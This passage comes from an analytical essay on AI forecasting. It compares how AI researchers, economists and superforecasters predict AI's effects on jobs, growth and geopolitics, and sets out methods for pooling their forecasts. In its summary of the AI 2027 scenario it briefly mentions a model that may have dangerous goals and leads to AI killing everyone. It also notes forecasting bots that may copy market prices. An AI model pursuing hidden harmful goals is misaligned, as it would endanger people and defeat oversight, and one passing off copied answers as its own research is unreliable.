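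For AI, the two conditions favour specialists most on short-term technical questions. Benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends, and a researcher who predicts next year's score will soon know whether she was right. But this feedback only helps people who pay attention to it. The domain experts made better AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament, but that may have been due to optimism rather than learning from feedback.

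Nobody has had useful feedback on forecasting the arrival of AGI, because by most definitions it has not arrived. A researcher who makes twenty-year forecasts could learn from perhaps two mistakes in a career. The environment may also become less regular if AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI. Past trends could then be a poor guide, and experience with them could even be a disadvantage.

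Specialists might still have an advantage like that of the nuclear experts, because AI also depends on physical things. People who know how long it takes to build a chip factory or connect a data centre to the power grid can identify plans that are impossible by a certain date, which helps to rule out dates that are too early. Their knowledge is much less useful for predicting whether AGI will arrive ten or forty years after the machines are ready, because that depends on what researchers still have to discover.

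The nuclear specialists' skill would also be less useful for dating AGI, because they were good at ranking countries, and the first AGI is a single event with nothing to rank it against. An AI specialist's knowledge may show more clearly in questions that allow a ranking, such as which of ten tasks AI will learn first.

Superforecasters have practiced for years on short-term geopolitical questions with prompt feedback, but the research on transfer gives little reason to expect the full benefit to carry over to a technical question about the 2040s. Leech and Yagudin suggest, with only 40% confidence, recruiting machine-learning professionals who are keen on forecasting, because understanding the subject could matter a lot in a field this complex.

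Staff at AI companies are in the best position to learn from feedback, because they see the results of experiments months before anyone else. But they will learn much more if they write down a probability before each experiment. Otherwise, a researcher surprised by a new model can easily come to believe they had expected it.

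## AI researchers' forecasts of jobs, growth and geopolitics

AI researchers who forecast unemployment, economic growth or conflict between states have to make assumptions about how employers and governments will behave. Economists, in turn, can't estimate AI's effect on the economy without assuming something about what it will be able to do.

### From a capability to its effects

A new capability has to pass through several steps before it changes society, and each step needs different knowledge to predict.

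| Step | Example from medicine | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs a task well | A model finds pneumonia in a set of test X-rays | AI researchers |
| A company turns it into a usable product | The model works on other hospitals' scanners, and a regulator approves it | Engineers, doctors, regulators |
| Organisations adopt it | Hospitals buy it, and doctors rely on it | Managers, insurers, historians of technology |
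| Jobs and output change | Hospitals hire fewer doctors, or order more scans | Labour economists |
| Firms and governments respond | Legislators change liability rules or pay for retraining | Lawyers, political scientists |

AI researchers have the clearest advantage on the first step. They keep some of it on the second, because they know how models fail on unfamiliar data. They probably know less than a hospital's finance director about whether the hospital will buy the product.

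Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives separate probabilities for AI's capability and its use in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. From then, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs in less than three years and a 50% chance in less than ten. He bases this delay on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, but shortens it because AI has spread faster so far.

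Alexander also gives the best reason to think that technical knowledge stays useful on the later steps. Companies adopted computers slowly partly because they had to hire IT staff and buy specialist software, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and train the employees. How fast AI spreads would then depend partly on how capable it is. But greater capability wouldn't remove legal barriers such as medical licensing, and Alexander thinks regulation accounts for almost all of the chance that the gap will last more than ten years.

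Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out where three of the AI 2027 scenario's authors agree with two of their critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until it exists, all five expect AI to spread gradually, and they expect most people whose tasks it takes over to switch to other tasks. AI 2027's forecast of an early economic upheaval therefore depends almost entirely on strong AGI arriving early.

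The two sides also agree that AI may soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but disagree about what that would mean for jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* treats some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take until 2026, which has now arrived.

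Hinton was soon right on narrow tests. In 2017 a team at Stanford reported that its CheXNet model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Deena Mousa's article in the magazine *Works in Progress*. But most of these models detect only one condition or a few, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Models are also often less accurate on scans from hospitals whose data they weren't trained on.

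Demand for radiologists grew anyway. Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, though much of that rise was due to inflation. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

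Even AI that read images perfectly would not have made radiologists unnecessary. In one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI had done all the interpretation instantly, a department could have handled the same number of scans with 64% of its staff. If faster and cheaper reading had then led doctors to order 56% more scans, the department would have needed its full staff again.

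Hinton's forecast therefore went wrong at several steps. Companies turned the capability into narrow products, hospitals used them to assist radiologists, and demand for scans kept rising. An AI researcher could have predicted some of the technical problems, but predicting the rest required knowing how hospitals work.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This reasonably defends his technical claim, but his advice to stop training radiologists was a forecast about the labour market. American radiologists usually train for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had followed his advice, far fewer new radiologists would have qualified from about 2021, and the shortage would be worse today.

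Critics of AI forecasts often cite this forecast about radiologists because it failed so clearly. An example chosen for that reason can't show how often AI researchers' forecasts about jobs are wrong. It also doesn't show that radiologists' jobs will be safe from the more general systems of 2026 and later.

### Amodei and entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast is open until May 2030. He said "could" and gave no probability, so he can defend the warning even if unemployment never reaches 10%.

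His unemployment forecast doesn't follow from his forecast of job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) classifies about 20% of the US labour force as white-collar, meaning business and analytical roles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a quarter of those jobs are entry-level. If half of them disappeared and nobody found other work, unemployment would rise by about 2.5 percentage points. A broader definition of white-collar work would give a larger rise, but unemployment of 20% would almost certainly require heavy job losses among experienced or manual workers too.

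The unemployment rate is also an awkward measure of job losses, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose that, of 100 adults, 59 have jobs and three are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 3 out of 62, or 4.8%. If AI eliminates six jobs and all six people keep looking, the rate rises to 14.5%, in the middle of Amodei's range. If all six instead retire early or go back to college, it rises to only 5.4%. Labour economists know to also look at the participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

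The employment evidence so far fits Amodei's warning about young workers better than his unemployment figure. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less affected workers. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but reported no widespread displacement. A gap can also open because firms hire fewer beginners or because other groups do well, so the figure doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs.

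Other studies reviewed by Karger and colleagues make it less clear that AI is responsible for the decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect the decline to be larger at firms that use it. Another study found that employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. A third found that the overall mix of occupations has hardly changed.

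Most forecasters expect much less unemployment than Amodei suggested, even if AI improves very quickly. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. AI industry and policy professionals were gloomier, but their median forecast for 2050 was only 8%, even assuming rapid progress. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

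Experts can give these medians and still think a disaster is possible. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the combined forecast for the rapid scenario gave a probability of about 14% that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. The rate is about 62% today, so that would mean tens of millions of people without work. Many economists would probably have agreed with Amodei if he had said there was a 10% chance of something like this within a few decades.

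People have made similar warnings before. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* quotes the description of a 1978 BBC television programme, which said that the microprocessor would "cost millions of jobs" and asked why nobody was talking about it. The predicted mass unemployment never became permanent, and most earlier alarms about machines turned out the same way. This history is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 20% unemployment by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt one about AI that can do every job, because the microprocessor left people plenty of other work to move to.

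### Acemoglu's assumptions about AI

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known sceptical estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

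He multiplied three numbers:

share of tasks AI can affect × share worth automating × cost saving per task

He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by how much the economy spends on them. About 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On each of these, AI would save about 27% of the labour cost, or roughly 15% of the total cost once capital is included. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%.

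The calculation is simple economics, but its inputs are largely judgements about technology. The 20% came from 2023 ratings of which tasks a model like GPT-4 could help people do in half the time. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system. The 27% was the average from two early experiments on writing and customer support. Acemoglu was therefore forecasting ten years of AI progress from the systems of about 2023.

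The first two numbers are out of date. In 2023, few people were assessing AI that could work on its own for hours, but by May 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Companies can also use one general model for many tasks, so the cost of custom vision systems is a poor guide. The 27% saving is harder to judge. AI probably saves more than that on some tasks today, but in METR's randomized trial, experienced developers worked more slowly when they used it.

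Small changes in these assumptions have a large effect because Acemoglu multiplies them. Doubling all three raises his estimate eightfold, to about 0.55 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of what GPT-4 could do with additional software and calculated 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's original figure. Their result depends on how much of the work is profitable to automate and how widely firms adopt the technology.

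Even if Acemoglu underestimated what AI can do, his final number isn't necessarily too low, because slow adoption could cancel out the error. Productivity grew by an average of about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, and an extra 0.07 points would be too small to detect. We won't know the ten-year result until 2034. But his number isn't independent evidence that AI will have little effect, because he assumed much of that at the start.

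### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

Acemoglu's assumptions about AI are no longer typical of his profession. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The study is separate from LEAP, though many of the same researchers worked on both. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and then forecast the US economy.

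In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Yearly GDP growth, late 2040s | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050, if rapid |
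|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The economists and AI experts gave nearly the same chance of substantial AI progress but differed more about its effects. If progress is rapid, the AI experts expected economic growth in the late 2040s to be almost two percentage points higher than the economists did, and workers to receive 40% of the country's output, compared with the economists' 45%. But disagreement was greater within each group than between the two groups.

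The economists expected the economy to change little, mainly because new technologies take decades to raise productivity. They gave electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to a shorter summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these problems.

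The economy would double in 20 years at the 3.5% yearly growth that economists expected in the rapid scenario, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. By 2050 it would be about 25% larger than in their overall forecast. Still, no group's median was close to the 30% yearly growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

I find the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario hard to accept as a central estimate. Growth has stayed between about 2% and 4% for decades, but over that time people had to do most of the work and all of the research. The scenario removes much of that need for people. In some economic models, growth keeps accelerating if AI can automate both production and research, because more output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas. The economists could still be right if only people can do a few of the tasks, since those tasks would hold back everything else, as talking to patients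 does in radiology.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disputes over AI's economic effects are really disputes about the technology. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the economists' long-run forecasts, and found that most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If so, asking AI researchers how fast the technology will improve would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

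That conclusion is limited because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 can still disagree about how much it will improve over the next twenty years, and the test would count that as a disagreement about economics.

The sample also has weaknesses. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121, probably partly because the survey took about eight hours. They classed only two of the economists as well known, and the participants were younger and less experienced than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

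In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity as a technology of the century, and another 35% that it will rank even higher, with agriculture or the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. In LEAP's first waves, however, the experts' median forecast was that AI would assist with only 18% of American work hours by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 10%.

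In April 2026, the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast date for automated coding. But the World Economic Forum's *Global economic outlook hangs in balance between geopolitical headwinds and AI boost* reports that chief economists surveyed that month expected productivity gains in almost every industry to take longer than they had thought in January. Healthcare and construction were among the industries with the longest added delays. Both forecasts could be right, because AI can write software long before hospitals reorganise to use it.

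How governments respond to AI will depend on voters as well as experts. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists wanted the government to pay for retraining workers whose jobs AI threatens, but only 14% supported guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 57% of the public. An economist who forecasts policy from what other economists would recommend could therefore easily be wrong.

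### Rivalry and government control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* forecasts politics as well as technology. In its scenario, China concentrates its AI research in a single state-backed effort in 2026, then steals the leading American company's best model early in 2027. The White House gradually tightens its control over the company. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may have dangerous goals, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep racing China. The scenario has two endings, one in which they keep racing and AI eventually kills everyone, and another in which they slow down and keep control.

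The two governments behave this way because they believe that a lead of a few months in AI could decide which country dominates the world. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives reasons to doubt this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), published before the scenario. He argues that the country that gained most from past industrial revolutions was the one that spread new technologies throughout its economy, which wasn't always the one that led in inventing them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use new machinery. If AI is similar, a stolen model would help China much less than a workforce able to use it.

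The team behind the scenario responds to such arguments in Asterisk. They accept that AI will spread gradually at first, but they expect the comparison with earlier technologies to stop holding as strong AGI approaches. AI that could do research on its own might give a country better weapons before most of its firms had changed how they work. Although a political scientist can't tell from history alone whether such AI is close, AI researchers can't tell from their experiments whether leaders in Beijing would respond to it with theft, threats or an offer to negotiate.

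The scenario's general prediction of a US-China rivalry over AI was not bold. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, asked a crowd of forecasters about AI and security years before the scenario appeared. The two outcomes it judged most likely both included rising US-China tension and more American military spending on AI research. The scenario's more distinctive predictions are about the theft, the government takeover and the timing, and most of their dates haven't arrived. Its authors also warned that their uncertainty grew substantially beyond 2026.

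China specialists were mostly thinking about subjects other than AI in 2026. Before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a working group of specialists on the two countries described what each leader wanted: beef, Boeing aircraft and soybeans for Washington, and trade, technology and Taiwan for Beijing (NCAFP, 2026). The item closest to AI was China's wish for looser controls on high-tech exports. The group wrote that the prospects for a comprehensive agreement "appear dim". The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks* for 2026, however, left out China and Taiwan because its analysts thought a summit would keep tensions down.

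In September 2026, after another summit, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal only after a theft and a far more dangerous race. The real talks began earlier and in a calmer atmosphere, which is somewhat at odds with the scenario. But rivals can keep racing while they talk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for more than twenty years.

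A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it is far from the government control described in *AI 2027*. But the scenario puts the tightest control in late 2027, so it is too early to say that the forecast was wrong.

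Alexander has since given a more modest political forecast than the scenario might suggest. In Astral Codex Ten he estimates that if the US wanted to pause AI development and approached China, there is a 15% chance the talks would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most people working on AI safety. China is behind and would gain from the extra time, but he reports that China experts in Washington consider it a very difficult negotiating partner. He is right to consult specialists, but he names none of them, so readers can't check their track records.

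Specialists in politics don't agree with each other either. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* collects forecasts from scholars in several disciplines and notes that neither Washington nor Beijing has reached a clear consensus.

### When political forecasts need technical knowledge

Political and security experts can also go wrong by assuming too little progress in AI. The clearest example is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

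The median respondent thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but when the researchers tested existing models, they found that the models already did. The experts may have understood epidemics very well, but a government that used their 0.3% would have been relying on an outdated view of what AI could do. The 1.5% estimate may not be right either, because it assumed several abilities and the test covered only one. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

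Not all political analysts underestimate AI. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025, and their scenarios for the next decade included AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, said in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that if current trends held, AI would be able to carry out week-long projects on its own in 2026. That may have been too optimistic, since AI was still far from completing such projects 80% of the time in METR's tests in May, though CFR didn't say how reliable it expected AI to be.

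OpenAI compares the present with the early Cold War, when political leaders and technical experts had to work together for decades to understand how new weapons had changed international security. The company has an interest in governments listening to AI developers, but the comparison is reasonable. Physicists could explain what a hydrogen bomb would do but knew less than diplomats about what Moscow would accept in a treaty.

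LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, shows how hard it is to predict politics even with knowledge of both AI and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about authoritarianism in the ten largest economies, eight of which are democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of those democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship. Whether a democracy becomes authoritarian also depends on its courts, army and elections, which few computer scientists or economists study.

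Respondents to the same survey forecast when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's choice to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one argued that governments usually regulate how a product is used once it has been released.

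On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models were already public, so the order didn't count as a restriction on release. The forecasters who had paid attention to Mythos were right that AI had become capable enough for the government to intervene soon, and those who knew how governments regulate correctly predicted the form of the intervention.

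## How to weigh and combine forecasts from specialists and generalists

Someone who asks AI researchers, economists and superforecasters whether AI will cause mass unemployment by 2035 will probably get very different answers. They then have to decide whom to believe, or how to combine the answers into one probability.

### Whether to defer to superforecasters on AI

In 2026, AI safety researchers and forecasters argued online about whether superforecasters' opinions on AI should change anyone's mind. The researcher who started the argument thought these opinions should have almost no effect. He would defer to people who have a good record on the same subject, who work in a field such as mathematics where colleagues can check the results, whose arguments keep changing his mind, or who are honest and much smarter than he is. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI.

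His best evidence was that superforecasters had repeatedly expected AI to do much worse on benchmarks than it did, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament. He knew of no systematic forecasts by superforecasters about AI's effects outside benchmarks, such as revenue, so their accuracy there is unknown. Nobody, including superforecasters, has a track record on questions about AI in the 2040s.

A former employee of a forecasting website who had asked many superforecasters about AI said they often knew almost nothing about the arguments for expecting it to transform the world, and weren't curious about them. If that is typical, superforecasters gave low estimates without considering those arguments, so their estimates are little evidence against them. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, most of them superforecasters,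 spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their estimate of the danger.

A defender of superforecasters replied that the important questions about AI require knowledge of the technology, of regulation, and of how technologies spread, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. The defender thought that a "domain expert" is often just a person with strong opinions about a complicated subject, and that people who can't find a clear expert are too quick to trust themselves instead.

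The defender then accused the researcher of circular reasoning for using his own opinions about AI to decide that superforecasters reason badly about it. The researcher answered that anyone judging whether a person argues well has to use their own judgement. He thought the real disagreement was whether to start from the base rate for new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or for new species more intelligent than the existing ones. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show that someone will choose well between these base rates.

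People's views on AI partly determine whether they become specialists in it. Those who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so a survey of these researchers will find a lot of concern whether or not it is justified. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. However, superforecasters who become worried about AI may also give up general forecasting to work on it, which would make the remaining group less worried.

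We can't tell which group to trust from their incentives either, because AI safety researchers would lose status if the danger from AI turned out to be small, and AI companies would lose money if the public thought it was large.

### How much a better record should count

The defender proposed starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards the people who have predicted AI better, but didn't know how far to move and asked for someone to do the maths. The 2022 tournament allows a rough calculation. On each of the four AI questions, the domain experts gave the actual result about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so a reader who began with even odds on which group predicts AI progress better would end up more than 98% sure that it was the experts.

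That is far too confident, because the four results weren't independent. Treating them as a single question with a typical ratio of 2.8 leaves the reader only 74% sure. That figure applies only to test scores, and on climate technology the superforecasters did better than the specialists.

It makes sense to give much more weight to people who follow AI closely when forecasting next year's benchmarks. But their record on the four questions is a poor reason to adopt their views on unemployment or war, since none of those questions was about either.

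### Why people should write down their own estimate first

The researcher who criticised superforecasters wanted people to defer less in general. He argued that groups reason better when each member tries to understand the subject. If members keep adjusting their views toward each other's, the group produces fewer new ideas, and people end up with opinions they can't explain as well as the person who first held them.

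Deference can also make a pooled forecast worse. Suppose five people study a question separately. One estimates 80% and the other four estimate 20%, so their average is 32%. Suppose the first person then announces 80%, and each of the others in turn announces the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the forecasts they have heard. They say 50%, 43%, 39% and 36%, and the group's average rises to 50%. It rises because each later forecast partly repeats the first person's estimate, even though nobody has learned anything new about the question.

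The defender suggested a sensible compromise, arguing for your own view but letting other people's views influence what you do. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2030 can say so in public but leave their pension fund alone because most forecasters disagree.

### Three ways to average

If three people put the chance of AGI by some date at 1%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 24% and the median is 10%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three forecasts have odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. The cube root of their product is about 0.119, which converts back to a probability of 11%.

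| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1%, 10%, 95% | 35% | 10% | 22% |

The mean is right if you think only one of the three forecasters understands the subject but have no idea which. Each forecast then gets a weight of one third, which gives 24%. But the highest forecast largely determines the mean, and it makes almost no difference whether the sceptic says 1% or 0.01%.

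The median suits large surveys in which some people may have misread the question, answered carelessly or exaggerated to make a point. But it ignores useful information, since the confident forecaster in the table can go from 60% to 95% without changing the median. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions. For numerical questions it averages the forecasters' whole probability distributions, which preserves a small group's belief in an unusual outcome.

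The geometric mean of odds works best for a few careful people who have each weighed real evidence. It gives weight to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which matters because a forecaster needs strong evidence to go from one to the other. But a single careless answer near zero can lower the result sharply, and a single forecast of 0% makes it zero whatever the others think.

This method also gives the same result whether the three people pool their forecasts before or after hearing news that multiplies all their odds by the same factor. Suppose the news triples their odds. Their forecasts become 3%, 25% and 82%, and the geometric mean of the odds triples too. The order does matter with the ordinary mean, because averaging their new forecasts gives 37%, while tripling the odds of their old average gives 48%.

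### When a pooled forecast should be more extreme than its members

Suppose two people both give an AI company a 50% chance of releasing a new model this year. One learns that the company has bought the chips it needs and moves to 70%. The other learns that it has hired a large safety-testing team and also moves to 70%. Any average of their forecasts is 70%. But each fact raised the odds from 1 to 7/3, so if the facts are independent signs of a release, someone who knew both would have odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or 49/9, which is a probability of about 84%.

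Pooling the two forecasts by squaring the odds, which forecasters call extremizing, therefore gives a better answer than either person could give alone. But if both people had read the same article about the chips, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the right answer would still be 70%. Most real cases are in between and call for raising the odds to a power between one and two.

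Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because squaring the odds assumes that everyone started at 50%. Suppose that two people started at 10% and that separate evidence raised each of them to 30%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would be at 62%. Squaring the odds of a 30% forecast lowers it to 16%, even though both pieces of evidence favor the event. Pooling AGI forecasts this way would require knowing where the forecasters started, which they rarely publish.

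People who forecast AI in public mostly read the same benchmark results, the same METR reports and each other. If ten of them move their dates earlier after the same report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that report, so there is usually little reason to extremize their combined forecast (push its probability closer to 0% or 100%).

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI systems that forecast real events, shows how closely forecasts can match a shared source. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and entrants can see the market's current probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the results, found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One leading system was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of the questions. We can't tell from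 the data whether such systems copied the price or reached it through their own research. Either way, if several of them agree with the market, an analyst shouldn't count each one as separate evidence.

Extremizing can also correct for forecasters who are each too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models hedge towards 50%. They may say 60% when 85% would be justified. Pushing their forecasts away from 50% made them noticeably more accurate. If human experts are right only 70% of the time when they say 90%, their forecasts should be moved towards 50% instead.

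### Weighting experts by test questions

The averages above give everyone equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown that they can accurately judge how uncertain they should be. Analysts have used it for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where data are scarce and they have to rely on experts.

Each expert gives three values for every quantity, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. Some of the quantities, often about ten, are test questions whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

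An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would fit this pattern as badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can earn a high weight by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Experts' weights can differ greatly. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. Six of the true answers fall outside the first expert's 90% ranges, three on each side, so her calibration score is about 0.10. Ten fall outside the second expert's 90% ranges, five on each side, so the score is about 0.0001. If their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get several hundred times as much weight as the second.

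Robert Clemen pointed out in 2008 that Cooke's method must also do well on questions that weren't used to set the weights. When he tested it on such questions, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke ran the same kind of test on 33 newer studies, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. That is good evidence for the method, though Cooke was testing his own invention, and the studies were mostly about physical, medical and environmental quantities.

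Metaculus has run a similar test with AI forecasting systems, or bots. In spring 2026 it ranked 173 bots by their results on one set of questions, combined the best ones into teams, and scored the teams on 99 other questions. Teams of two to ten did better than the best bot alone. Performance declined as teams grew from ten members to around 50, then stopped declining. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament the ten best bots almost matched a team of ten professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 bots was clearly worse. Adding forecasters to a pool therefore doesn't always improve it, and past results can help to decide whom to leave out.

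Suitable test questions for AGI forecasters are hard to find. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores, chip production or AI companies' revenue. But in the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who didn't, so such questions might give both camps about the same weight. The answers to many benchmark questions also depend on how fast models improve, so an expert could get a high weight for one lucky guess about that speed.

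Test questions can still help if analysts choose different ones for each subject. AI researchers could answer questions about what models will be able to do next year, and economists could answer questions about how many firms will use them. Analysts could then use the scores to judge whose forecasts to trust on each subject for the next few years, though not on the arrival of AGI.

### Giving each part of a question to the people who know it

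Forecasters can split a question about AI's effects into the steps from capability to outcome, so that nobody has to guess about a field they haven't studied. In an invented example, an analyst wants to know how likely unemployment is to exceed 10% in 2036. She asks AI specialists for the chance that AGI, on an agreed definition, will arrive by the end of 2035, and they say 50%. She then asks economists for the chance of such high unemployment, and they say 30% if AGI arrives by then and 3% if it doesn't.

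| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | High unemployment if it arrives | High unemployment if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and economists, each on their own subject | 50% | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |
| One confident specialist on everything | 90% | 90% | 3% | 81% |

The first result is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03, or 16.5%. Suppose an AI specialist is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 and 90% sure that it would cause high unemployment, and accepts the economists' 3% estimate for high unemployment if AGI doesn't arrive by then. His result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 81%.

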